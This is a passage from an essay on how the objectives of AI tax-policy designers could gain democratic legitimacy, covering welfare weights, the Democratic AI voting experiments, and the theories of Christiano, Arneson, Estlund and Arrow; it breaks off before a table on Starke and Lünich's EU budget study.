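G is the average weight on people above that income, scaled so that the average for the whole population is 1. The number *a* describes how quickly the population thins out at higher incomes. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people's incomes respond when they can keep more of each extra pound. Solving for G gives:

G = 1 − a × e × τ/(1 − τ)

Suppose the imaginary country's old tax had a top rate of 40 percent, and *a* is 2. If *e* is 0.25, then G is two-thirds, so the tax implies that a pound to a top earner is worth two-thirds of a pound to an average person. If *e* is 0.5, G falls to one-third, and if *e* is 0.75, it falls to zero. The same tax could therefore imply moderate concern for top earners or none, depending on an elasticity that economists find hard to measure.

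The AI Economist's simulation shows how badly this could go wrong. An ordinary statistical estimate put the elasticity at around 0.87, but the Saez tax performed best when the researchers set the elasticity at around 3, largely because the formula leaves out how agents affect one another's incomes. Suppose a government used 3 to set its taxes and placed no value on extra money for top earners. A researcher who applied the inverse-optimum method with 0.87 would conclude that the government valued extra money for top earners at 71 percent of the average.

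A deeper objection, which holds even with the right elasticity, is that taxes reflect power as well as values. The imaginary parliament kept its vineyard deduction for the sake of the coalition, but an economist using the inverse-optimum method would take it as evidence that society values a pound more in the hands of a vineyard owner. The same method, applied to British taxes from a time when few working men could vote, would presumably have implied that society put a high value on extra income for landowners. An AI policy designer that took its weights from this method would treat the results of past lobbying as the country's idea of fairness.

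Defenders argue that these taxes carry more democratic authority than an economist's preferred formula because elected parliaments passed them. This argument has some merit, but members of parliament voted for tax rates, not weights, and often did so as part of a bargain over something else. Some of them may also have been wrong about how people would respond. It's hard to hold them to account for a value judgement that a researcher attributed to them afterwards.

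The method is also circular when used to design a new tax, because it picks the weights that make the existing rates optimal. An AI policy designer that maximised social welfare with those weights and the same assumptions about behaviour would have no reason to change the rates. Any change it recommended would come from a difference between its simulator and the economist's model, or from a wider class of tax rules.

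Using inferred weights as the objective would therefore be a mistake, but they are useful as a check. A finance ministry could tell parliament that the current tax makes sense only if a vineyard owner's pound counts for twice as much as a baker's. Members could then defend that weighting or change the tax.

### Surveys

Researchers could also describe two households to people, ask which should get a £1,000 tax cut, and estimate weights from thousands of answers. This would include people who don't vote and have no lobbyists, and it could pick up views that standard formulas leave out. Manski points out that economists usually assume people care only about their own circumstances, when they may also care about how income is distributed, what governments and other people do, and the method used to combine everyone's preferences.

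The answers would depend on the wording. "A family on £20,000" and "a family that receives £8,000 in benefits" could describe the same family, but I doubt respondents would be equally sympathetic to both. Respondents also risk nothing by answering carelessly. And if most of them dislike immigrants or single men, the survey will give those people low weights, which is the problem of majority power that Scharpf raised. A survey can show that an objective matches public opinion, which may help with perceived legitimacy, but not that the objective treats unpopular people fairly.

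The survey company can answer for its sample and questions. The politician who decided to follow the survey has to answer for the weights, because the finance committee cannot hold the average respondent to account.

### Official guidance

Governments already publish rules for comparing gains and losses. British civil servants use the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) to assess spending proposals and regulations, and may apply its principles to taxes. Under the current edition, dated 5 February 2026, they should examine how costs and benefits fall on different groups. They should also estimate the effects on each group's welfare if redistribution is an aim of the policy or its distributional effects are highly significant. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* reports that the new edition restates the importance of this analysis but adds no major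 new guidance on it.

The Green Book leaves decision makers to balance distribution, risk, public cost and benefits that can't be priced, and it warns that no single summary measure is enough to judge value for money. An AI policy designer maximises a single measure of that kind. A ministry could use the Green Book to assess the schedule that an AI found, but it couldn't claim that the AI's objective came from the Green Book, which doesn't set the government's objectives.

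When the Treasury compares costs and benefits at different dates, it has to decide how much less an extra pound is worth to future people, who will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for the elasticity that measures this, but assumes 1.0. If someone used these numbers to compare people today, an extra pound for the person on £20,000 would count 5 times as much as one for the person on £100,000 at 1.0, about 8 times at 1.3, and about 11 times at 1.5. Using 1.0 for discounting doesn't commit the Treasury to using it for a tax schedule.

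The United States briefly had an official formula. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's executive office, tells agencies how to analyse regulations in a document called Circular A-4. The version of 9 November 2023 allowed them to multiply each income group's gains and losses by:

weight = (group's median income / national median income)^(−1.4)

With a national median household income of $75,000, a dollar to a household on $25,000 counts as about $4.66, and a dollar to a household on $400,000 counts as just under 10 cents. If OMB had chosen 1.0 instead of 1.4, the values would have been $3 and about 19 cents.

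The updated circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. In February 2025 OMB rescinded it and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* dates the reversal to January, probably because the new administration's executive order came first. The reversal followed a change of president, not any change in the value of money to poor households.

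Economists had disagreed about the weights from the start. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against them. Kenkel, who submitted detailed comments on the draft, argued that the revision departed from the standard, efficiency-based form of benefit-cost analysis. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues instead that weighting treats people equally, because a dollar then represents the same amount of well-being whoever receives it. Its author had worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, so agencies can evidently produce such analyses.

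Leaving out the weights is also a value judgement, because standard analysis adds up what people would be willing to pay for a policy, and rich people can pay more. Manski discusses a review of criminal justice research that acknowledged this kind of analysis could favour moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. Economists usually reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the people in the poor neighbourhood would lose police without receiving any compensation.

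The clear advantage of official weights is that somebody is responsible for them. OMB published a draft, invited comments, responded to them and issued the final version under its own name. Voters then elected a president whose administration scrapped it, which is how accountability is supposed to work. The weights could justify treating different regulations consistently while they were in force, but not a tax schedule meant to last for decades, because one administration supported them and its successor did not.

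Guidance also contains exceptions that a programmer could easily miss. American agencies value preventing one expected death at about $12 million, whatever the person's income. The 2023 weights would have changed this to about $56 million for someone in a household with an income of $25,000 and $320,000 for someone in a household with an income of $1 million. OMB told agencies not to apply the weights to these values. If a ministry copied the formula into an AI's objective without that instruction, the AI would value a life in the poorer household at 175 times a life in the richer one.

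### Who should choose

Kasy argues that the people affected by an AI system's decisions need effective control over its objective. For a national tax, parliament is the obvious body to exercise that control. Economists can estimate how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, philosophers can test the reasons for choosing an objective, and surveys can show what the public thinks. But the public can't vote out economists, philosophers or pollsters, and the company that supplies the software has even less claim to decide.

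The best argument against this is that parliaments often agree on a policy without agreeing on why. A socialist may support a top tax rate of 40 percent because she wants more equality, a conservative because he wants to pay off the national debt, and a party representing vineyard owners because it won them a deduction. If they had to agree on a social welfare function first, they might never pass a tax. Vague aims sometimes make compromise possible, but an AI policy designer can't work with them.

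Parliament could avoid some of this by asking for several searches. The ministry might run the AI with ε at 0.5, 1, 1.4 and 2 and publish all four schedules, along with the weights and tax bills for typical households. Members who disagree about fairness might still prefer the same schedule. They might also pick the value of ε that most benefits their own voters and invent a principle to justify it, but they would have to do so in public, with the other three schedules available for comparison.

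It would be much worse if the ministry settled the objective privately. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results. An official would only need to lower ε from 1.4 to 0.4 in one line of code, and the AI would then find a schedule that scores well on an objective parliament had never approved.

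## What does it show when people vote for an AI-designed rule?

A government could tell an AI policy designer to win votes instead of writing a formula for fairness. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), who worked mostly at DeepMind, introduced this approach in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They argued that it spares AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective. Their system learned a rule for sharing out money in an online game, and most players voted for it over rules that people had devised. But the players knew very little about what they were voting for, and the richest player in each group often voted against the AI's rule.

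### The game and the training

In each round, four players receive coins. One player, the "head", gets 10. The three "tail" players all get the same number, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8 in unequal groups and 10 in equal ones. Chance decides who is the head. Players put as many coins as they like into a shared fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among them.

The group earns most if everyone puts in all their coins. But if the rule divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, because the other three share the remaining 1.2. She earns more by keeping her coins and still taking an equal share of the fund.

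The AI's rule had three main rivals. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of her own coins that each player put in. Suppose the head puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the tail players each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it like this:

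| Rule | Head gets back | Each tail player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head gets back less than she put in, so she has a reason to stop contributing. In an early trial, tail players under this rule quickly learned to contribute more, but heads with poorer partners did not, which left less to share. A popular rule therefore has to discourage free riding while still giving the head, who has the most to give, a reason to contribute.

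An AI that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people can play, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate the choices of roughly 4,000 earlier participants. The AI policy designer tried out rules on these virtual players, whose votes came from a formula, and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on new people, added those games to the training data and trained again.

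The final rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but returns almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It does not depend on earlier rounds, so the researchers could draw it as a simple chart.

### The votes

New groups played ten rounds with equal shares, then ten under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, in an order that varied between groups, and then voted. The researchers also tested the rule against human referees who divided the fund, and against a rule from an AI trained on simulated players who maximised only their own earnings.

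| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule, all groups | Tail players, unequal groups | Heads, unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 72% | 44% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 77% | 22% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 50% | 56% |
| AI trained on selfish players | 57.2% | 56% | 71% |
| Human referees | 62.4% or 63.3% | 69% | 45% |

The last two columns come from adding up the vote counts in the journal version, which Koster, Balaguer and their co-authors published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Most of its headline figures match the earlier preprint, but it gives a vote share of 62.4 percent against the human referees where the preprint gives 63.3. The journal version's chart shows 138 votes out of 219, or 63.0 percent, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

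Both the preprint and the journal version report that the AI's rule won 47.4 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule under the most unequal conditions, with no reliable difference between the two. But this figure matches the preprint's combined counts for groups in which tail players had 2 coins and groups in which they had 4. In the 2-coin groups, where inequality was greatest, the AI's rule won 43.5 percent according to the preprint's table and 46.0 percent according to the journal's chart.

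The groups in which everyone had 10 coins also raised the overall result to 54.5 percent. The AI's rule won 64.5 percent of the votes in those groups, but only 51.8 percent across all the unequal groups. So the AI's rule clearly beat two familiar ways of sharing money, but where there was inequality to correct, it roughly tied with a third rule that is simple enough to state in one sentence.

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They divided the fund afresh in every round, taking about 33 seconds on average. Voters were therefore comparing the AI's fixed rule with decisions amateurs made as they went along, and only in groups where the tail players had 4 coins. The vote gives little evidence of how the AI would do against a rule that experienced tax officials had drafted.

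### What the players knew

Players saw the two rules as "referee A" and "referee B", each with its own colour and symbol. The instructions explained the game but not how either referee divided the fund, so players had to judge from experience. In one way this is better than an ordinary vote on a tax, because the players had already tried both rules, while the dentist in the imaginary country may struggle to work out what a new tax schedule will do to her. But a country can't easily try two tax systems for a few years each before choosing.

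The players also didn't know which referee was an AI. Koster and Balaguer acknowledge that players might have preferred a human referee had they known, and that describing the rules in words might have changed the votes. The experiment therefore can't show how people feel about living under a rule they know an AI designed, which is a large part of the rule's perceived legitimacy.

After voting, players answered seven questions about the referees. The referee they said would leave them better off was by far the best predictor of their vote, although their views on fairness and cooperation also helped predict it. Koster and colleagues conclude that the voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested.

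People often vote this way in real elections, so it doesn't discredit the result. But the game couldn't test for the duty to obey that Scharpf associates with legitimacy, because it had no equivalent of tax evasion. A player who disliked the winning rule could keep all her coins without breaking any rule.

### What the vote decided

The researchers describe the vote as a majoritarian election, but a lottery picked the rule for the last four rounds, and each rule's chance of winning equalled its share of the group's votes. If three players voted for the AI's rule and one voted for the rival, the rival still had a 25 percent chance. This was sensible for an experiment, because each vote added 25 percentage points to the chance of the rule it supported, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. But people would be outraged if a parliament passed a tax by 60 votes to 40 and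 then drew lots to decide whether it took effect.

In training, the AI maximised the total number of votes, not its chance of winning a majority. Suppose a divisive rule has a 90 percent chance of winning each of the three tail players' votes and no chance of winning the head's. It collects 2.7 votes on average. A broader rule with a 70 percent chance of winning each of the four votes collects 2.8, so an AI that maximises votes would choose it. But if a rule needed at least three votes to pass, and players decided independently, the divisive rule would pass 73 percent of the time and the broader one 65 percent. An AI trained to win majorities might therefore have treated the head worse than this one did.

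The stakes were low. A game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8, and the vote affected only the remaining four rounds. Voting for a rule that might cost her 50p doesn't show that a person would accept the same rule for her pension.

The researchers also chose the options, and did so fairly carefully, by running a tournament among rules that blended the three traditional ones. The virtual players liked the liberal egalitarian rule best, so the AI's rule was put up against the strongest rule in that family. The preprint presents the choice of rivals as one way humans keep control of the process. That's true, but the people who choose the options have that control. The players couldn't amend the AI's rule, propose their own, or vote to share out the starting coins more equally, which a tail player with 2 coins might have demanded first.

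*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes a related criticism of methods that collect individual preferences and combine them into an algorithm. Using the assignment of students to schools as its example, it argues that this kind of participation may hold back progress towards justice. For instance, a family can rank the schools on a list but can't use the ranking to object that all of them are short of teachers.

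The researchers also chose the electorate, which was made up of people in Britain and the United States who had signed up for paid online tasks. Choosing the voters this way doesn't make the vote unfair, because they were voting on a rule for their own game, but it gives them no authority to choose a rule for anyone else. Koster and Balaguer accept a version of this point, saying that their results don't support government by AI and that elected representatives should still decide which policies to put into practice.

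### Votes as an objective

Letting people vote doesn't remove the welfare weights discussed in the previous section. In training, each virtual player chose between the AI's rule and the rival according to a formula:

chance of voting for the AI's rule = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

Here *d* is the player's total payout from the fund under the AI's rule minus her total under the rival, divided by the number of coins she receives each round. Suppose both rules pay each player the same total, and the AI can give one player one more coin. For a tail player who receives 2 coins a round, *d* rises by 0.5 and her chance of voting for the AI's rule rises from 50 to 67 percent. For the head, *d* rises by only 0.1 and the chance rises to about 53 percent. The AI therefore has a much stronger incentive to give the coin to the tail player.

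The researchers had evidence for this formula from their pilot games, in which payouts relative to starting coins predicted votes better than anything else. But the tail player gets more weight because her vote is easier to win, not because anyone has decided that her need is greater. If she is so far behind under the AI's rule that *d* is −3, an extra coin raises her chance of voting for it from about 1.5 percent to 3 percent. Helping her then gains the AI very little support, although she may need the coin more than before. Political parties have a similar incentive to neglect people who will never vote for them.

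The virtual players' votes were also an imperfect guide to how real people voted. The AI's rule won between 51 and 52 percent of the virtual vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. By the journal's counts, real players' support for it ranged from 46 percent in the most unequal groups to 65 percent in the equal ones. A simulated vote therefore can't replace a real one, because a finance ministry that relied on it could announce a narrow victory for a tax that the public would reject.

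### The richer minority

In unequal groups, 77 percent of tail players preferred the AI's rule to the libertarian rule, but only 22 percent of head players did. The head players had reason to object, since the AI's rule moved money from them to the others.

Koster and Balaguer accept that their method could let a majority exploit a minority. They argue that the problem is less serious in their game because its starting conditions resemble real income distributions, in which disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones. They also suggest adding protection for minorities to the AI's objective, much as many countries protect them in law.

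The first part of this reply works only if the minority is rich. People with severe disabilities are also a minority, and an AI that maximises votes could cut their benefits to pay for a small tax cut for everyone else. This part of the reply also assumes that a loss to a rich person matters less than a gain to a poor one. Many people would agree, but that is a moral claim, and the vote was supposed to make such claims unnecessary. Adding protections to the objective is a better idea, but somebody has to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, so the researchers would again be choosing part of the objective themselves or asking a parliament to do it.

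Heads had some protection in the game because the others needed their money. The AI trained on selfish simulated players learned to pay the tail players and neglect the head. Real heads soon stopped contributing, which left the whole group poorer, and most players voted for the original AI's rule instead. So even a selfish majority had a reason to treat the head reasonably well. A surgeon who can work less or emigrate has similar bargaining power, but someone who depends on a disability benefit doesn't.

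### Other ways to vote

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) used the same game but trained the AI in simulated elections against copies of itself, so they didn't have to choose a rival. To learn how people vote, they had groups play twice under the same rule and say which game they preferred, so the two games differed only in how the players happened to behave. After seven rounds of this, with 1,656 participants, the AI had learned a rule similar to the earlier one from about a quarter as many games.

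This time the majority's choice decided which rule a group played under at the end. The AI's rule won 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. If players had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly 6 percent of the time (the reported p-value is just under 0.06). That narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard, so the result is modest evidence that people preferred the AI's rule. The method also requires people to live under unfinished rules while the AI learns. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that this could be harmful outside a game, and suggest limiting the available policies in advance.

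Zhang and colleagues, whose scheme has people vote on the objective, contrast it with Democratic AI, in which people vote on the rule. They argue that a vote on objectives need not follow majority rule, so it might do more to protect minorities. Their example is a simulated orchard where agents pick apples and a central planner taxes them. The planner maximises:

η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the worst-off agent)

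In the orchard, η is the average of the agents' selfishness scores, which range from 0 to 1, and no agent casts a vote. If the scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then η is 0.5, and total apples and the worst-off agent's apples get equal weight. Zhang and colleagues published the code without experimental results, so the example shows how such a scheme could work but not whether people would accept it.

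If real people reported their preferred η and the planner took the average, they would have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose nine voters report 0.5 and the tenth wants 0.6. An honest report moves the average to 0.51, but a report of 1 moves it to 0.55, which is closer to what she wants. Using the median instead of the average would remove this incentive, provided everyone wants η as close as possible to their own favourite value.

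Players in Democratic AI knew what each rule had paid them, but not why. Someone who votes for an objective such as η = 0.5 has a different problem, because she knows the aim but can't tell how much tax she will owe. A parliament that chooses an objective and later votes on the resulting schedule, as in the imaginary country, gets both kinds of information.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) also simulated the politicians. Language models played workers with different jobs and opinions, and another model, the planner, set their taxes. In some runs, the workers could vote at the end of each tax year to replace the planner with a challenger, after reading both candidates' platforms. Unlike players of Democratic AI, they could remove the designer after seeing its results.

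In simulated elections run by Karten and colleagues, voting didn't always help the minority. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner and left the third about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and social welfare jumped when a good tax schedule appeared and drifted when a poor one was in force. Karten and colleagues take these results as a sign that their simulation captures realistic politics. But language models learn from a great deal of political writing, so a simulated majority may exploit a minority only because majorities usually do so in that writing. The elections also don't show what people would accept, since every voter was a language model.

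An older project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), gave people a more active part in writing the rule. The researchers worked with a service that transports donated food and must decide which organisation receives each donation. Sending food to the nearest one saves volunteers' time, but a more distant one may need it more. Each participant built a computer model of their own views on such trade-offs, and the models then voted on the participants' behalf. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the paper's summary also reports that procedural fairness improved.

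Unlike the players in Democratic AI, these voters had to think about what the rule should take into account, and they did so for a service they knew. That gives the result a better claim to input legitimacy. It's harder to get voters to do this for a national tax, because few people have a settled view on how capital gains should be taxed. Someone must also decide how much each group's votes count. If eight recipient organisations and three employees each build a model, giving every model one vote lets the recipients outvote the staff who have to keep the service running.

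A model of someone's views can also go out of date. A volunteer who cared mostly about short journeys might change her mind after seeing which neighbourhoods went without food, but her model would keep voting for short journeys until someone asked her again.

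## Does legitimacy come from the vote or from the results?

Some philosophers, called proceduralists, think people should obey a law because they all had an equal say in making it. Instrumentalists think a government earns the right to make laws by producing good results, and they value elections as a way of getting those results. David Estlund takes a view between the two. These views are hard to tell apart for ordinary taxes, because the same parliament supplies both the vote and the results. An AI policy designer could separate the vote from the results by finding an excellent tax that nobody voted for.

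### The case for an equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the idea that justice requires society to advance everyone's interests equally. But citizens who must live under one set of laws disagree about what justice requires, and human understanding is too limited to settle the matter. So citizens must be able to see for themselves that they are treated equally, and their rulers' confidence that they are is not enough. As *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarises his argument, only democracy meets this condition. A citizen who thinks her tax is unfair can still see that her vote counted as much as her neighbour's.

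Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that citizens ought to obey a law when they all had an equal say in it, because someone who disobeys fails to respect the others as equals. On this account, the dentist who evades tax deprives a hospital of money and also treats her own opinion of the tax as more important than everyone else's. That would be wrong even if her opinion were correct, so the argument supports the kind of duty that Scharpf associates with legitimacy.

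Jeremy Waldron puts more weight on disagreement in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). People need common laws even though they disagree about justice. Agreeing to obey only just laws wouldn't help, since they disagree about which laws are just. Majority voting lets them reach a decision while counting each person's view equally.

Giving everyone an equal say doesn't entitle the majority to do anything it likes. Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* derives democracy, liberal rights and an economic minimum from the same principle of public equality. A majority that voted to leave some citizens destitute would therefore violate the principle that gives its votes authority.

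### The case for good results

In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, Arneson (2003) accepts, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic, because democracy, when legitimate, produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. If another system reliably produced better consequences, he would have no reason to insist on elections.

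The neighbour's vote helps decide how much the dentist pays, so a right to vote is a right to some control over other people. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a set of notes on Arneson's work, gives his premise that only good effects can justify a right to significant power over the lives of others. Driving licences work like this. The state lets people drive because driving is useful, and takes the licence away from people who drive too dangerously.

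A proceduralist can reply that one vote among millions carries almost no power, and that taking away the neighbour's vote would only give someone else more. But together those votes decide what the dentist pays, and Arneson can still ask what justifies that combined power.

*Democracy is not intrinsically just* also rejects the argument from publicity. An instrumentalist might point out that patients prefer a treatment that works to one they understand but that fails. This is a fair point about medicine, where doctor and patient usually agree on what counts as a cure, but it is less convincing for taxes, because a dentist and a cleaner can disagree about what a good result would be.

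Arneson's test is harder to pass than it may appear because it applies to a way of governing over many years. An AI policy designer does not earn the right to set the next tax by designing one clever one, just as a parliament can pass a foolish tax and still be legitimate.

### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people probably know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this entitles them to govern. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A financial adviser may know much better than his client how to invest her savings, but he still needs her permission to move the money.

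Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that rule by experts does not have one. If a country gave extra votes to graduates, others could reasonably object, without having to prove it, that graduates may share a bias that cancels out the benefit of their education. The same objection applies to choosing the best AI policy designer, since people would have to agree on a test for "best" and on who should run it.

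Estlund doesn't think equality is enough either. Tossing a coin to choose between two taxes gives everyone equal influence, because no one has any, but hardly anyone would regard the result as authoritative. A legitimate procedure must also tend to produce better decisions than chance would. Estlund compares such a procedure to a jury trial. A jailer should normally carry out a sentence even if he believes the jury made a mistake, because jury trials are reasonably good at finding the truth and people with very different views can accept them. Estlund calls this position epistemic proceduralism.

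### Two AI-designed taxes

Suppose again that the minister imposes an AI-designed tax by decree, this time with a welfare function that her officials chose. Proceduralists would deny that this tax has authority, however well it performs. The dentist might still have good reasons to pay, since hospitals need the money. But if she evaded the tax, she would not be overriding a decision that she and her fellow citizens had made as equals.

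Instrumentalists could accept the tax only if someone showed that letting the AI set taxes produces better results over time than every feasible alternative. One alternative is a parliament that uses the same AI for advice. It would get most of the benefit and could repeal a tax schedule that turned out badly, so it would be hard to beat. The AI's own score couldn't settle the comparison, because it measures success by the objective that people dispute. Estlund would add that even if the officials had found the correct welfare function, they would still need to explain why citizens who reasonably reject it should obey them.

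Suppose an AI-designed tax wins a referendum against the old one by 60 percent to 40. This looks much better to a proceduralist, although it depends on how much the voters controlled. *On Having an Equal Say* compares an expert witness with a juror. The witness may decisively influence the verdict, but only the jurors have the power to reach it. An AI policy designer can be like the witness as long as citizens or their representatives make the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* similarly concludes that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI systems would damage legitimacy, which leaves room for AI in other roles.

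The comparison also shows how the referendum could go wrong. Jurors need protections and resources so that others cannot quietly take the decision away from them. Voters who have no control over the options, like the players in Democratic AI, make the decision in name but have little of the jurors' power. If the winning tax took away the income that disabled people need to live on, it would breach Christiano's economic minimum despite the 60 percent vote.

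An instrumentalist treats the referendum mainly as evidence of how well the tax will work. Voters know a lot about their own lives, so their support suggests that the tax will not make most of them miserable, but it is weak evidence of how the tax will affect investment in ten years. Estlund would want to know whether the debate before the vote made a good decision more likely. Democratic AI's votes would do rather poorly on his test because no debate preceded them.

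### Votes that go round in circles

A vote may also fail to produce a stable winner. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each wants as many coins as possible.

| Division | Anna | Ben | Carla | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | 0 | Q |
| Q | 0 | 60 | 40 | R |
| R | 45 | 0 | 55 | P |

Ben and Carla both do better under Q than under P, so Q beats P. Anna and Carla both do better under R than under Q, so R beats Q. But Anna and Ben both do better under P than under R, so P beats R and the group is back at P.

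An equal split doesn't solve the problem, because Anna and Ben would vote for P instead. A majority can vote down any division, because somebody must have some coins and the other two can gain by taking them and sharing them out.

The order of the votes then decides the result. If the group first chooses between P and Q, Q wins and then loses to R. If the group starts with Q and R, R wins and then loses to P. Whichever division enters last wins, so the person who sets the order has far more than an equal say. An AI policy designer that had to find a tax that beats the current one would have the same advantage. With voters this selfish, it would succeed every year, and whoever decided when to stop the search would in effect choose the tax.

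The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn people's individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society, and asked for four things:

- The method must work whatever rankings people have, and its own ranking must be consistent, so that if society puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z.
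- If everyone prefers X to Y, society must too.
- Society's ranking of X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.
- No single person's preferences may always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method can satisfy all four conditions. Majority voting satisfies the last three, but the example of Anna, Ben and Carla shows that it can fail the first.

Democratic decisions can be legitimate even if they don't express any real will of the people, though some theorists have concluded otherwise. Christiano's and Viehoff's arguments require only that people made the decision as equals, which can be true even if a different majority could have overturned it. If parliament adopts R after a debate in which anyone could propose alternatives, Ben has the same reason to respect R as he would have had to respect any other result. The cycle does undermine the claim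 that a rule must be the public's favourite because it won one vote, and an AI company might be tempted to make that claim. The cycle also means that having an equal say includes sharing control of the agenda.

Votes don't always cycle. If voters are choosing a single flat tax rate, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from her favourite, the median voter's favourite beats every other rate. Votes on a schedule with seven brackets are much more prone to cycling, because there are many ways to take money from one group and divide it between two others.

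### What a welfare function assumes

A social welfare function cannot cycle, because it gives every option a number and numbers have an order. But it needs a way to calculate those numbers. Adding up the coins doesn't rank P, Q and R, since each total is 100, and neither does comparing the worst-off person under each option, since that person always gets nothing. One alternative is to treat each person's well-being as the square root of her coins, which makes extra coins worth less to those who already have many, and add up the three results. The middle column below shows these totals. The last column shows the totals if Carla gets twice as much well-being as the others from any given number of coins.

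| Division | Total if all three benefit equally | Total if Carla benefits twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| P (50, 50, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Q (0, 60, 40) | 14.07 | 20.40 |
| R (45, 0, 55) | 14.12 | 21.54 |

P comes first in the middle column and last in the other. Carla would vote the same way in both cases, because she always prefers 55 coins to 40 and 40 to nothing, so her ballot cannot show which column is right. Arrow's framework uses only people's rankings, which don't show whether a coin does more for Carla than for Ben. A welfare function avoids the cycle because whoever chooses it assumes an answer to that question. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not avoid the problem without a common scale for comparing the measurements.

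There is nothing wrong with comparing people in this way. Nurses do it when they decide whom to treat first, and few people doubt that a meal does more for someone who is starving than for someone who has just had lunch. Manski recounts that in the 1930s and 1940s economists tried to avoid such comparisons by studying only Pareto efficiency, which an arrangement has when nobody can gain without someone else losing. Critics complained that this answered very few questions. It can't help us choose how to divide all 100 coins among Anna, Ben and Carla, because every such division is Pareto efficient.

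When an AI policy designer maximises welfare, somebody has already settled the conflict between the three by deciding how to compare them, so the AI's solution is not neutral. An instrumentalist who says that the AI produces the best results has to defend that way of comparing them, and a proceduralist will ask who chose it.

### Choosing how to choose

People may also care about the method itself. Ben might want a majority vote even if a welfare function would give him more coins, and Carla might want a method that always protects the worst-off. Manski suggests that economists could find out which methods people prefer. But those preferences would differ, so someone would need another method to combine them, and people could disagree about that one as well. He concludes that welfare economics apparently can't rest entirely on people's preferences.

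Voting on the method might not end the argument. Suppose the three rank the methods like this:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Majority vote | Highest total well-being | Protect the worst-off |
| Ben | Highest total well-being | Protect the worst-off | Majority vote |
| Carla | Protect the worst-off | Majority vote | Highest total well-being |

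Majority voting then beats total well-being, total well-being beats protecting the worst-off, and protecting the worst-off beats majority voting, so the group's preferences about how to avoid cycles also form a cycle.

People eventually have to rely on a principle that they did not choose by any such method. Christiano relies on equality and Arneson on good consequences, and neither can say that the public chose his principle. Equality is probably easier to defend to people who disagree about taxes, because someone who rejects a particular set of welfare weights may still accept an equal vote as a fair way to decide. But a member of a permanently outvoted minority could reasonably prefer a formula that takes account of her needs.

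### What people regard as legitimate

Experiments can't settle which of these theories is right, but they can test whether people react to AI as the theories might suggest. Engel and his colleagues looked at whether people value a say for its own sake. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which went to charities from a list of ten. By default, the recipient was picked at random, but participants could pay for a system in which their votes influenced the choice. The more influence a system offered, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most participants also expected to find the others' choices acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say largely so that they could direct the money to recipients they favoured.

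This counts against the view that people value participation above all, but it doesn't refute proceduralism. Christiano and Viehoff make a claim about what citizens owe each other, and citizens can owe each other respect even if they think mostly about the money.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, tested reactions to AI more directly. In April 2019 they showed each of 572 members of a German volunteer panel one of three descriptions of how the EU might set its annual budget. In one, politicians drafted and negotiated it as they do now. In another, an AI calculated the "optimal" distribution, auditors checked it, and two members of the European Commission signed it. In the third, an AI proposed a budget that politicians could debate and change. Participants rated the process on five-point scales. The table shows how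 far each AI process's ratings differed from those for politicians alone.

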